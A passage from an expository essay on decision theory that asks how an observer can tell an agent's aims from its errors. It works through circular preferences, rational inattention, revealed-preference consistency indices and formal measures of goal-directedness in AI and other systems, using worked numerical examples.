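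The rule gives sensible results in the easy cases. Courtesy is a good reason not to take the last apple, so Sen's guest is consistent. Nothing we know about Ben makes juice better when it replaces tea than when it replaces coffee, so his preferences are still circular. Maurice's case is harder. Mamou takes the rule to imply that staying at home is a single outcome for him. But it may be rational to care about one's reputation for courage, and if so, staying at home can count as more than one outcome under the rule.

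To apply the rule, then, an observer must already have views about what is worth caring about. Broome turned this into an argument against followers of David Hume, who wrote that someone could prefer the whole world's destruction to a scratched finger without going against reason. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of Humean. Both believe that no single preference is irrational. An extreme Humean stops there, whereas a moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences, such as circles, are irrational. Broome's argument against the moderate Humean is roughly this:

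1. If observers may divide outcomes without limit, any pattern of choices can satisfy transitivity.
2. So transitivity excludes some choices only if it is sometimes irrational to prefer one finely described outcome to another.
3. A Humean can't accept this, because it would make a single preference irrational.
4. So a Humean must allow people to choose in any pattern whatsoever.

Ben's six outcomes illustrate step 1. The philosopher James Dreier challenged step 2 by arguing that Maurice's own attitudes can set the limit. We can ask Maurice whether he cares about the relation between staying at home and the trip he turned down. He is irrational if he hadn't noticed that his choices go in a circle, or if he doesn't care about that relation. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering. Maurice can never face that choice, because the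 first outcome occurs only when the alternative is Rome, but he can still have a preference.

Mamou replies with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to her home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. She fails Dreier's test, because she prefers the mountains to her home whether or not she could have gone to Rome, yet her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Mauricette distinguishes between two ways of visiting Rome, so we should have asked her about Rome. Mamou considers a version of the test that covers every such distinction, and objects that people would have to evaluate many impossible choices before they could count as rational. An observer could avoid that by first asking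 people what they care about.

Mamou would reject step 3 instead. On this account, decision theory starts from a description of the options and assumes it includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice is irrational if {Rome, mountaineering, home} is a full description, but he may not be if it leaves out something he cares about. Moderate Humeans can require consistency within a description without taking a view on which description is right. We would need a separate theory of how to represent decisions to settle that, and nobody has yet worked one out.

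Decision theories that are less sensitive to how options are described still require the observer to describe them. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, the value of staying at home is the average of the values of the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose staying at home is worth 10 if Maurice doesn't look like a coward and 2 if he does, Rome is worth 8, and mountaineering is worth 6. When the alternative is Rome, he is sure he won't look like a coward, so staying at home is worth 10 and he stays. When the alternative is mountaineering, he is sure he will, so staying at home is worth 2 and he goes. The calculation accounts for both choices, but the observer still had to decide that it should include whether Maurice looks like a coward.

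Mamou's account may rescue the moderate Humean, but it makes errors harder to attribute. In a famous experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the certain option, most people chose the gamble. These answers conflict only if people care about how many live and die and not about how the outcomes are described. As Mamou notes, an observer could always explain the switch by the description rather than by an error in the agent's reasoning. Broome's rule would not allow that explanation here, because the wording gives no good reason to choose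 differently.

### Accepting the circle

One can also defend a person with circular preferences by denying that rational preferences must be transitive, which doesn't require redescribing anything. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, describes Fred, a hungry man who can buy pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca for $6. A difference of $2 hardly matters to him, but a difference of $4 does. He compares two meals by adding the gain or loss in taste to the gain or loss in money.

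| Change | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| From spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| From saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every change is an improvement, so Fred's preferences form a circle. The two gains in taste together equal the loss on the way back, but saving $4 at once matters to him far more than spending $2 twice.

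Baumann argues that Fred is not irrational because he can't do any better. A sensible person caught in the money pump would simply stop trading. More controversially, Baumann also thinks we can't fix the problem by giving each meal its own value, because desirability is always relative to an alternative. But a person can surely consider three meals together, and if Fred is going to eat, he has to choose one of them somehow.

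Like Tversky's employer, Fred has a definite rule, which we can use to predict his other choices. If he weighs differences in the same way for other meals, he should prefer a somewhat better dish at $8 to the saltimbocca, but still prefer the pizza to that dish. Baumann does not extend this defence to Kurt, who cares only about taste and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana. Transitivity seems to be part of what it means to prefer one taste to another, so Baumann considers Kurt irrational. If Ben cares only about taste, he is like Kurt. For Fred's defence to apply to him, we would need to find something else he cares about.

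### Which desires an observer may attribute

Lewis and the philosopher Susan Hurley argued for limits on which desires an interpreter should attribute. Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others, and that an interpreter should prefer to attribute desires for natural things. Someone who takes care of her health probably wants a long life. Her behaviour so far might fit equally well with a conditional desire, to live long only if she was not born on a Monday, but we shouldn't attribute that desire to her. Hurley argued similarly that consistency conditions have no content unless there are substantive limits on what can count as a person's reasons.

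Broome's rule depends on whether a preference would be rational, whereas Lewis and Hurley's limits depend on whether it is plausible to attribute. Suppose a woman has hated odd-numbered hotel rooms all her life and regularly pays extra to avoid them. Broome's rule might not let us treat rooms 11 and 12 as different options, since it is hard to see why the number should matter. We would then have to call her inconsistent, although she knows what she wants and consistently chooses it. It is more accurate to attribute the strange desire to her, and we can still criticise it.

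The consistency conditions give no grounds for criticising an aim itself. In *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, Piper considers someone who spends his evenings howling at the moon, and argues that the model of rationality as maximising utility can't explain why his aim seems irrational. Many Humeans would say the aim is unusual but not irrational. Whether or not they are right, he makes no mistake when he goes outside to howl, unless he wanted something else more.

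Such limits make an unusual desire harder to establish but don't rule it out. Lewis considers both how natural an interpretation is and how well it fits what the person does, so enough evidence can outweigh a lack of naturalness. The hotel guest has complained to receptionists, paid for upgrades and slept badly in room 11, so an observer can be confident about her desire. Nobody has comparable evidence that Ben cares about drinking juice instead of tea. Piper also warns that adding restrictions to preference rankings doesn't protect their consistency and only reduces the number of cases the theory covers. An observer who wants to identify errors can accept this, as long as he doesn't claim that the theory covers everyone.

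### Knowing the aim and predicting the next choice

Examples like the guest's led Sen to call the idea of internal consistency of choice "essentially confused", because whether choices are consistent depends on the chooser's aim. If the guest were alone in her own kitchen, it would be puzzling for her to take an apple when there were two but refuse the last one.

Sen's argument applies to judgments of consistency as well as inconsistency. If we don't know what Ben wants, we have no grounds for either. An observer who explains away the circle with "juice instead of tea" is proposing an aim, and he needs as much evidence for it as someone who says that Ben likes tea best and keeps failing to choose it.

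An observer can test a proposed aim by checking what it predicts about choices they have not yet seen. If Sen's guest is avoiding rudeness, she should take the last apple once her host says there are more in the kitchen, and she should also leave the last slice of cake. If Maurice is worried about looking like a coward, he should stay at home when nobody will ever know he could have gone mountaineering. These predictions could turn out to be wrong. By contrast, "juice instead of tea" predicts only that Ben will keep choosing juice over tea, which an observer could have predicted without attributing any aim to him.

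A reason would make the description more informative. Suppose the juice is next to the tea but far from the coffee, and Ben takes juice to avoid waiting for the tea to brew. The observer could test this explanation by having the tea ready when Ben arrives. If he takes tea, the observer has learned something about his objective. If he still takes juice, the observer can invent another reason, but each new one should make us more suspicious. For the same reason, Kőszegi and Rabin rejected the idea that their gambler enjoys betting on tails. The observer can also accept an extra outcome only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

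Successful predictions still don't prove that a person wants what the new description mentions. In Osborne and Rubinstein's survey, more people chose camera B when the menu included an inferior camera C. An observer could treat "camera B with C on the menu" as a different and better outcome, and predict that inferior laptops will have the same effect on laptop sales. That prediction may well be correct, but few people would think that customers value owning something that was once on a menu with a worse model. The worse model more plausibly changed how they compared the other two. A correct prediction confirms that the menu affects choices, but the observer needs other evidence to decide whether customers care about the menu itself or whether it only affects how they pursue their aims.

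### Attention and computation as costs

Economists and psychologists often explain apparent errors as rational by including the effort of choosing in the objective. Anna may want the better drink but also want to spend little time choosing. If so, she will sometimes end up with the worse drink because finding out which was better wasn't worth the effort. This too redescribes the outcome, from "coffee" to "coffee, after very little thought".

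The economist Christopher Sims developed a version of this idea called rational inattention, which measures effort by the amount of information a person takes in. Suppose Anna has to work out each day whether she would enjoy tea or coffee more, and starts out thinking that either is equally likely. The better drink is worth Δ more to her, and she picks it with probability p. If each unit of information costs her λ, she chooses p to maximise

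pΔ − λ[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The expression in square brackets is the amount of information she needs. It is zero if she guesses (p = ½) and largest if she is always right (p = 1). At the best value of p, a little more accuracy would cost exactly as much as it gained her, so Δ = λ ln(p / (1 − p)). Rearranging gives

p = exp(Δ/λ) / (1 + exp(Δ/λ))

This is the logit rule. The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay proved a more general version in 2015. If Anna picks the better drink 80 per cent of the time, Δ is about 1.39 times λ. Her choice of the worse drink one day in five is a mistake if only the drinks count, but not if the effort of paying attention also counts, because she then chose the right amount of attention.

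The two accounts can make different predictions. Both imply that if the better drink becomes twice as valuable, the odds that Anna picks it rise from 4:1 to 16:1. But suppose she learns that tea is the better drink on nine days out of ten. If her errors come from a fixed amount of logit noise, she should still pick coffee on 80 per cent of the days when it is better. If she is rationally inattentive, she should stop checking and have tea every day, even when coffee is better. Becoming more than 80 per cent sure was not worth the effort of paying attention, and she is now 90 per cent sure before she starts.

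Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean showed in 2015 that the theory excludes some behaviour even if the analyst knows nothing about the cost of information. Given what she has learned, an agent must not be able to do better by taking y whenever she would have taken x. She must also not be able to gain overall by swapping the attention she gives to one problem with the attention she gives to another. To check these conditions, the analyst has to know what the options are worth to her, which he can arrange in a laboratory by paying for correct answers. In experiments of this kind, Dean and Nathaniel Neligh found that people were more attentive when it earned them more. But the standard measure of information did not fit the subjects' behaviour, and a more flexible cost fitted better.

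Resource rationality, developed by the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, applies the same reasoning to computation. On this view, the best way to think is the one that best balances the quality of decisions against the time and effort they take. One application is to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the number they started from. If people adjust their estimates in small steps and each step takes time, they should stop sooner when the penalty for delay is high and continue longer when the penalty for error is high. An experimenter can vary the two penalties and see whether the bias changes.

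An explanation that appeals to effort or discomfort is merely fitted when the only evidence for it is the choices it is supposed to excuse. Suppose an observer thinks that Ben likes tea best, and explains the eight times he took juice instead by saying that comparing tea with juice is tiring. This doesn't explain why Ben mostly took juice, because if he guessed to save effort, he would take tea about half the time. The observer must add that Ben starts out expecting juice to be better, or that asking for tea is itself unpleasant. Either might be true, and there might be evidence of it in how long Ben takes to decide or in what he drinks when someone else fetches it. Without such evidence, an observer who assumes a separate amount of effort or discomfort for each pair of drinks can fit anything Ben does.

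Even if we could measure exactly how much effort attention takes, Anna might still make mistakes. In the models, she pays the best amount of attention, and working out that amount usually takes no effort. But working it out is itself a hard problem. If we add the effort of solving it to her objective, she faces a still harder problem, and so on indefinitely. At some point it is simpler to accept that a person can pay too little attention to something she cares about, and that this would be an error.

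## Testing whether an agent has an objective at all

An observer can test whether an agent has an objective if he fixes the list of outcomes in advance, because he can then no longer explain away every conflict among the agent's choices. He compares the hypothesis that the agent maximises something and sometimes errs with the alternatives that the agent chooses at random or follows a rule that isn't based on a ranking of outcomes. Economists have mostly run such tests on purchases.

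### Two shopping trips

Suppose a woman has 20 to spend on rice and beans on each of two shopping trips. On the first, rice costs 1 a kilo and beans cost 2, and she buys 4 kilos of rice and 8 of beans. On the second, the prices are swapped, and she buys 8 kilos of rice and 4 of beans.

| | Rice | Beans | Cost on the first trip | Cost on the second trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First basket | 4 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
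| Second basket | 8 | 4 | 16 | 20 |

On the first trip she could have bought the second basket for 16 and spent the remaining 4 on more of both foods. If she always prefers more food to less, she must like the first basket better than the second. By the same reasoning, her choice on the second trip implies that she likes the second basket better than the first.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that circles like this are the only obstacle to finding an objective. If a record of purchases contains none, some continuous utility function that rises with the amount of every good will fit all of it. He later proposed an efficiency index for records that do contain circles. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, define it roughly as the largest fraction e for which some such utility function u satisfies, on every trip,

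u(basket bought) ≥ u(any basket costing no more than e × the amount spent)

With e = 0.9, the woman's basket only has to be at least as good as those costing up to 18. The other basket cost 16, which leaves 2 for extra food, so the contradiction remains. With e = 0.8, the limit is exactly 16 and she may like the two baskets equally, so her index is 0.8.

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, reports that most empirical papers would describe the shopper as wasting 20 per cent of her money. He objects that waste implies a goal she could have achieved for less, and no utility function fits her choices. The description would be true, however, if her utility from x kilos of rice and y kilos of beans were the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y. Both baskets would then have a utility of 16, and on each trip she would have paid 20 when she could have bought the other,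 equally good basket for 16.

But suppose she likes the first basket better. Her first purchase may then have been perfect, and all the waste happened on the second trip, when the better basket cost only 16. This is Ben's problem again, since we can't tell from the record which choice was faulty. Polisson and Quah defend the index with a more careful statement. Whatever well-behaved objective we attribute to her, she could have saved about 20 per cent on at least one trip without being worse off. There is also some objective by which she could never have saved much more than that. Echenique recommends this wording instead of "wasted income".

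If she has no objective, she hasn't wasted anything. She may follow a rule of spending four fifths of her money on whichever food is more expensive, which produces both baskets. Her index then measures how much an observer must overlook to treat her as a maximiser.

The score doesn't measure how often an agent must overlook something. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each switch between two sets of tastes. Under one set they spend nine tenths of their budget on the first good, and under the other they spend nine tenths on the second. Alice follows the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. At the prices in the example they both score 0.8, although a single objective explains almost all of Alice's purchases and only half of Bob's.

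### Would a random buyer pass?

An observer who finds no circle in two shopping trips has learned very little. To see why, suppose a buyer picks a point at random along each budget line, with every point equally likely. If she buys x kilos of rice on the first trip, she can afford (20 − x)/2 kilos of beans. On the second trip that basket would cost

2x + (20 − x)/2 = 10 + 1.5x

which is less than 20 only if x is below 6⅔, a third of the way along the line. Likewise, there is a one in three chance that her second basket would have cost less than 20 on the first trip. She contradicts herself only if both things happen, which has a chance of one in nine. So a buyer with no objective passes the test eight times in nine.

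The woman with the rice and beans did worse than most random buyers. To score 0.8 or less, a buyer must choose two baskets that would each have cost 16 or less on the other trip. A random buyer has a one in five chance of doing this with each basket, and a one in 25 chance of doing it with both. Her score is evidence that she was not maximising, but also some evidence that she was not choosing at random, and a rule about expensive food would explain both.

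With more budgets, random buyers are much less likely to avoid contradictions. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Each customer made 22 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts. The accounts had different exchange rates, and only one account, picked at random, would count. The customers' average index was 0.941, and 28 per cent of them were perfectly consistent. Only 1.5 per cent of simulated people who divided their tokens at random scored above 0.9.

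They then calculated the same index from the meat and vegetables these customers had bought over 24 months. The average was 0.946, almost the same as in the experiment, but customers who scored higher in one setting did not tend to score higher in the other. The rank correlation was close to zero, and it remained so with three other measures of consistency.

Scores were more consistent across experimental tasks than across supermarket purchases. Another 302 customers did the token task involving risk, a version in which they divided tokens between themselves and a stranger, and a task in which they bought ham and tomatoes. The correlation was 0.41 between the two token tasks, 0.31 between the risk and food tasks, and 0.25 between the sharing and food tasks. For supermarket purchases, correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 between food categories and from 0.11 to 0.19 between periods.

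Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be a set of separate skills. They may be right, but a noisy measure would also produce low correlations. Supermarket purchases respond to seasons and discounts, and index scores from one pair of years barely correlate with scores from another. On either explanation, one score can't measure how rational a person is in general. This makes it hard to read Davidson's "mostly rational" as a single quantity with a threshold, since a person could be well above the threshold in choices about tokens and well below it in choices about vegetables.

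The researchers also compared each person's spending record with scrambled versions of it. They kept her budgets fixed and randomly reassigned her spending shares among them 10,000 times. They counted her as an approximate maximiser if fewer than 5 per cent of the scrambled records were more consistent than the real one. In the first experiment, 77 per cent of customers met this standard, but only 23 per cent did in the supermarket, even though the average index was slightly higher there.

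A high index may therefore reflect the budgets more than the buyer. It can also result from habit. Someone who always spends about half her food money on meat will look consistent whatever the order of her purchases. The scrambling test may then not identify her as a maximiser, even if half is exactly the share she wants.

A buyer whose choices are consistent may have no view about what she wants. If she spends half her money on each of two goods, she will never contradict herself, whatever the prices, and she never has to compare two baskets. Chen and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people whose choices fit maximisation often follow simple rules that produce similar choices.

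### Scoring the three drink choosers

We can compare Anna, Ben and Clara with a random chooser too, by asking how probable each description makes the record. A fair coin gives every choice a probability of ½, so it gives a record of 30 choices a probability of (½)³⁰. The natural logarithm of this is −20.8. For a ranking with a tremble rate of r and k misses, the logarithm is

(30 − k) ln(1 − r) + k ln r

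The description with the score closer to zero predicts the record better.

The observer chose both the ranking and the error rate after seeing the record, which biases the comparison in the ranking's favor. We can correct for this with two deductions. If each of the six possible rankings was equally likely beforehand, the one he picked had a one in six chance, so we subtract ln 6, or about 1.8. For fitting the error rate, we subtract half of ln 30, or about 1.7, a standard approximation for one fitted number and 30 observations.

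Anna's best ranking fails to predict five of her choices, so r is one in six and the logarithm is −13.5. After the deductions her score is −17.0, which is 3.8 higher than the coin's. Since e^3.8 is about 44, the ranking beats the coin by 44 to 1. Ben's best rankings each fail to predict 12 of his choices. They score −20.2 before the deductions and −23.7 after, so the coin beats them by 18 to 1.

Ben could have a fixed favourite in each pair without having a ranking, so he isn't necessarily choosing at random. There are eight possible sets of favourites, including the two circular ones, so the first deduction becomes ln 8. Only six of Ben's choices don't fit his circle.

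| | Coin | Ranking with errors | Fixed favourites with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −20.8 | −17.0 | −17.3 |
| Ben | −20.8 | −23.7 | −18.8 |
| Clara | −20.8 | −24.3 | −24.6 |

The circle fits Ben's choices better than the coin by about 7 to 1, and better than the ranking by more than 130 to 1. Ben is inconsistent, but he is almost as predictable as Anna, since the circle matches 80 per cent of his choices and her ranking matches 83 per cent of hers. Of the three, only Clara is best described by the coin.

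These odds should not settle the matter by themselves. An observer who began by thinking a coin ten times as likely as any set of fixed favourites would still think a coin slightly more likely in Ben's case. The comparison also covers only the descriptions in the table, so Anna's 44 to 1 is no evidence against changing tastes, which fit her record without any errors.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) started from Dennett's intentional stance and applied this kind of comparison to anything that receives inputs and produces outputs. They describe a system as a device by giving a direct rule from its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent by stating what it optimises. We can describe any system either way, and they ask which description makes its behaviour more probable.

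A thermostat is a borderline case, because describing it as a device ("if it is too cold, start heating") is about as simple as describing it as having an objective ("keep the room near the set temperature"). A network that plays the board game Go well is easy to describe as trying to win, but very hard to describe as a device, because one would have to list a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights.

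Their calculation has four steps.

1. List the goals that the system might have, and work out the best actions for each goal in every situation.
2. Suppose that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Calculate the probability of the observed behaviour for each goal and each value of ε from 0 to 1, and take the average. Call this A.
3. List the possible devices and average over them in the same way. Call the result D.
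4. Start from even odds. The probability that the system is an agent is then A/(A + D).

The errors in step 2 are trembles, as in the ranking score for the drinks.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be to reach any one of the balloons. A device could react only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithms of A and D, so the description with the smaller number is the better one.

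| What the triangle did | Agent | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 11.3 | 18.2 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 72.0 | 83.5 |
| Changed balloons on the way, one goal allowed | 92.1 | 64.5 |
| Made the same journey, changes of goal allowed | 30.3 | 64.5 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 144.1 | 141.6 |

The 66-step journey is the most interesting for the theory of error because it shows that an agent can make many mistakes and still give strong evidence of what it is trying to do. The triangle took almost twice as long as it needed to, but the odds still favor the agent description by about 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach and something that merely reacted to walls would have been very unlikely to get there.

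The journey with the change of balloon looks mechanical if the triangle must have had one goal throughout, because many of its steps would be errors. If it may change its goal, those steps become sensible moves towards a balloon it later gave up on. The researchers set the chance of a change at step t to 1/(t + 1), so changes become less likely as the journey goes on. They hold that something can change its mind and still be an agent, as long as it does so rarely. Without that restriction, an observer could explain almost any wandering as a series of short, perfectly executed plans.

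For the random movement, the method gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, but neither the agent nor the device description is good. A description in which all four directions are equally likely at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than the device description by about 20 to 1. The method couldn't select this description because it compares only agents with devices.

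The same omission produces an odd result for the drinks. Suppose an agent has one of the six rankings, and a device has a separate fixed probability for each pair. By the formulas in *Agents and Devices*, Anna is an agent by about 2 to 1 and Ben is a device by about 22 to 1, which seems reasonable. But Clara also comes out as an agent, by about 4 to 1, even though no ranking helps predict her choices. This happens only because the agent description has one error rate to fit, while the device description has three probabilities. Her choices are more probable if she is tossing a coin than under either description. We therefore can't conclude that Clara has an objective, because she might not be choosing systematically at all.

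Letting ε run all the way to 1 also makes Anna's record exactly as probable if she ranks juice first and tea last and misses 25 times as if she ranks tea first and misses five times. An observer who counts five errors rather than 25 is assuming that people usually choose what they like better. This assumption is far weaker than Davidson's, but applying the method to her choices doesn't establish it.

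Orseau and colleagues also consider including every device that a computer program could describe. This causes a problem, because some of those programs compute how to reach a goal and then carry out the plan. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, and the device description is longer only by the length of the planning program. One remedy they discuss is to penalise programs that take a long time to run.

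### How much an objective helps prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett's idea, but it treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, whereas Orseau and his co-authors chose between two categories. It defines a system as goal-directed towards an objective to the extent that one can predict the system's behaviour by supposing that it optimises that objective. The paper calls this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness.

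To use it, the observer needs to know how an imperfect agent with a given objective would behave. For each level of success the agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it on average, so as to assume nothing else about the agent. For a single decision this gives the logit rule, with a number β that says how strongly the objective guides the choice. If β is zero the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. The observer picks the β that best predicts the actual behaviour. The score is

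average of [ln P(action, by the logit rule) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of actions available. It measures how much better the objective predicts than a random guess. If the system makes several decisions, the observer adds up the scores.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best logit rule also gives that move a probability of 80 per cent. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choice is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess scores ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

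A system that chooses at random scores zero, and so does one that can't affect whether the objective is met. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because a smaller β compensates. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since the position of the cheese predicts its movements perfectly. One could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

When the observer doesn't know the objective, he tries every objective in some class and keeps the one with the highest score. If the class contains all utility functions over the three drinks, Anna scores about 0.25 per choice and Clara scores zero. Ben also scores zero, because the logit rule that best fits his choices gives all three drinks equal utility. But if the class includes objectives that distinguish "juice instead of tea" from "juice instead of coffee", Ben scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that goes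 to the cheese four times in five.

So whether Ben counts as pursuing anything depends on which objectives the observer allows. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has this feature. If a system's own actions count among the things it might care about, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score. They answer the vacuity objection by considering only objectives about something other than the actions, such as where the mouse ends up. They add that a low score shows only a lack of evidence, since the system may be pursuing something nobody thought to measure.

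They tested the measure on simulated agents that had to get from one corner of a small grid to another without falling off a cliff. A wind sometimes blew the agents towards the edge. They built the agents to take the best action most of the time and err at a fixed rate, then scored each one both by the objective they had given it and by the best objective a neural network could find.

| Error rate | Score by the true objective | Score by the best objective found |
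|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Scores fall as errors become more common, as they should. But the gap between the columns is a concern for anyone who wants to use the measure to identify mistakes. At an error rate of 10 per cent, some other objective predicted the agent's behaviour much better than the one it was built to pursue. This is probably because disastrous errors are rare under the logit rule, whereas these agents were as likely to err at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. An observer who assumes the wrong noise model may therefore reject the true objective and count the wrong actions as errors.

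In another test, the agents made no errors, and the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the true objective fell from 37.8 to between 17 and 21, because success is weaker evidence that an agent was trying when more behaviors would succeed. The score for the best objective found stayed between 32 and 36, because the agents always went to the nearest part of the target and looked as if they wanted only that part. An observer would have attributed too narrow an aim to them, and might have called it a mistake if one had reached a different target square.

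The score also depends on the situations in which the observer sees the system. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if a single early action sends them to different parts of their environment. For example, someone who plays chess well and bridge at random would look purposeful or aimless depending on whether she went to a chess club or a bridge club.

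A related measure avoids testing objectives one at a time. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, imagine two ways of producing a pattern of behaviour. The first is to pick it at random from all possible patterns. The second is to pick an objective at random and then find behaviour that is nearly optimal for it. Their score is the probability that the second method produces the observed pattern, divided by the probability that the first does. These probabilities are hard to calculate, so they generated 10,000 small artificial environments and trained a classifier to distinguish behaviour that optimised something from random behaviour.

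The most useful clue was whether the behaviour included staying in the same place. Optimal behaviour stayed put less often and kept more options open. This generalisation is fair for objectives picked at random, but it could mislead us about a particular one. For example, a guard whose only aim is to stay at his post would look as if he had no objective.

### Whether the goal is in the eye of the observer

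Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model might give a different score.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples concern goals that can't be inferred from behaviour. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one wandering about. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, its movements don't show whether it wanted to be swallowed. The maximum-entropy measure can give zero in such cases, which Rajcic and Søgaard think is unhelpful because every possible behaviour then gets the same score. Zero still seems right as a measure of how much evidence the mouse's movements provide, though it doesn't prove that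 the mouse wants nothing.

Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. An experimenter can separate some of these aims by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse first, but there will always be finer distinctions that she hasn't tested. This matters for attributing errors because a mouse that takes a piece of cream cheese has made a mistake under some descriptions of its aim and succeeded under others.

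They also consider two mice competing for one piece of cheese. When the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To find out, the second mouse would need to know how the first expects it to respond, which depends on what the first thinks the second is thinking. The measures discussed so far assume a single agent whose surroundings don't reason about it. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that models without this assumption quickly become too large to compute.

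That is a serious practical limit, but there may still be a fact about whether the first mouse was bluffing. They raise this worry themselves, and say that failing to measure something may only show that the model is inadequate. A chess player who sets a trap that nobody else understands still knows that she did it on purpose.

The argument from the choice of model is stronger, though the inventors of the measures had already said much of it. *Agents and Devices* calls its definition of agency "relative" in its subtitle, and Orseau and colleagues describe the probability it yields as subjective. But this relativity is less arbitrary than the phrase "eye of the beholder" suggests. Two observers may disagree about whether Ben can care about "juice instead of tea", but if they tell each other which objectives they allow, they will agree that his score is zero on one list and 0.19 on the other.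 They can also use their lists to predict what he will drink when someone offers him all three, and one of them may be wrong.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

These tests measure how well an objective predicts everything a system does. One can also examine only the system's failures and check whether they all go in the same direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) does this for AI models by splitting their failures into bias and variance.

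The split comes from statistics. Suppose two cooks both need 100 grams of flour. One pours out 110 grams every time. The other pours 90 grams half the time and 110 grams the other half. For each cook,

average squared error = (average amount − 100)² + variance

Both have an average squared error of 100. The first cook's is entirely bias and the second's is entirely variance.

The first cook may be aiming at something else, or he may have the right aim and a false belief because his scales read 10 grams too low. The second may have an unsteady hand, or he may be following two recipes perfectly. An observer can infer from bias that the failures have a stable cause, but he still has to find out whether that cause is an objective.

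The split also needs care when there are only two options. If each wrong choice scores 1 and each right choice scores 0, someone who chooses wrongly with frequency p has a bias part of p² and a variance part of p(1 − p), which add up to p. Variance's share of the error is therefore 1 − p, which rises as errors become rarer. If the ranking tea, coffee, juice determines which choices are right, variance accounts for 82 per cent of Anna's error and only 50 per cent of Clara's, although Clara is the one who chooses as if by tossing a coin.

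Bias and variance can be measured only against a target, and for Ben the choice of target determines which is larger. If the target is the ranking tea, coffee, juice, 60 per cent of his error is bias, most of it from the eight times he took juice over tea. If the target is instead his own circular preferences, 80 per cent of his error is variance.

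## Why behaviour alone cannot separate aims from errors

An observer who measures how well an objective predicts someone's behaviour needs a noise model, and the wrong noise model can make the wrong objective predict the behaviour better than the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour is enough to infer both the objective and the pattern of errors. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not help.

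Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that studies how to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour. Most methods in the field assume that people choose the best action, apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn without that assumption.

### A dieter at parties and at home

A policy specifies the agent's action in every situation. An objective assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. A planner is a rule that takes an objective and returns a policy. It represents everything that turns what the agent wants into what it does, including sound reasoning, bias and forgetfulness. A pair (p, R) of a planner and an objective is a decomposition of a policy π if p(R) = π.

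Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so there is no concern about small samples, such as Ben's ten choices for each pair of drinks.

If a woman always eats cake at parties and fruit at home, and never faces any other situation, her behaviour can be divided into aims and errors in at least four ways.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|
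| Fruit in both places | Does what she wants, but can't resist cake at parties | Cake at parties |
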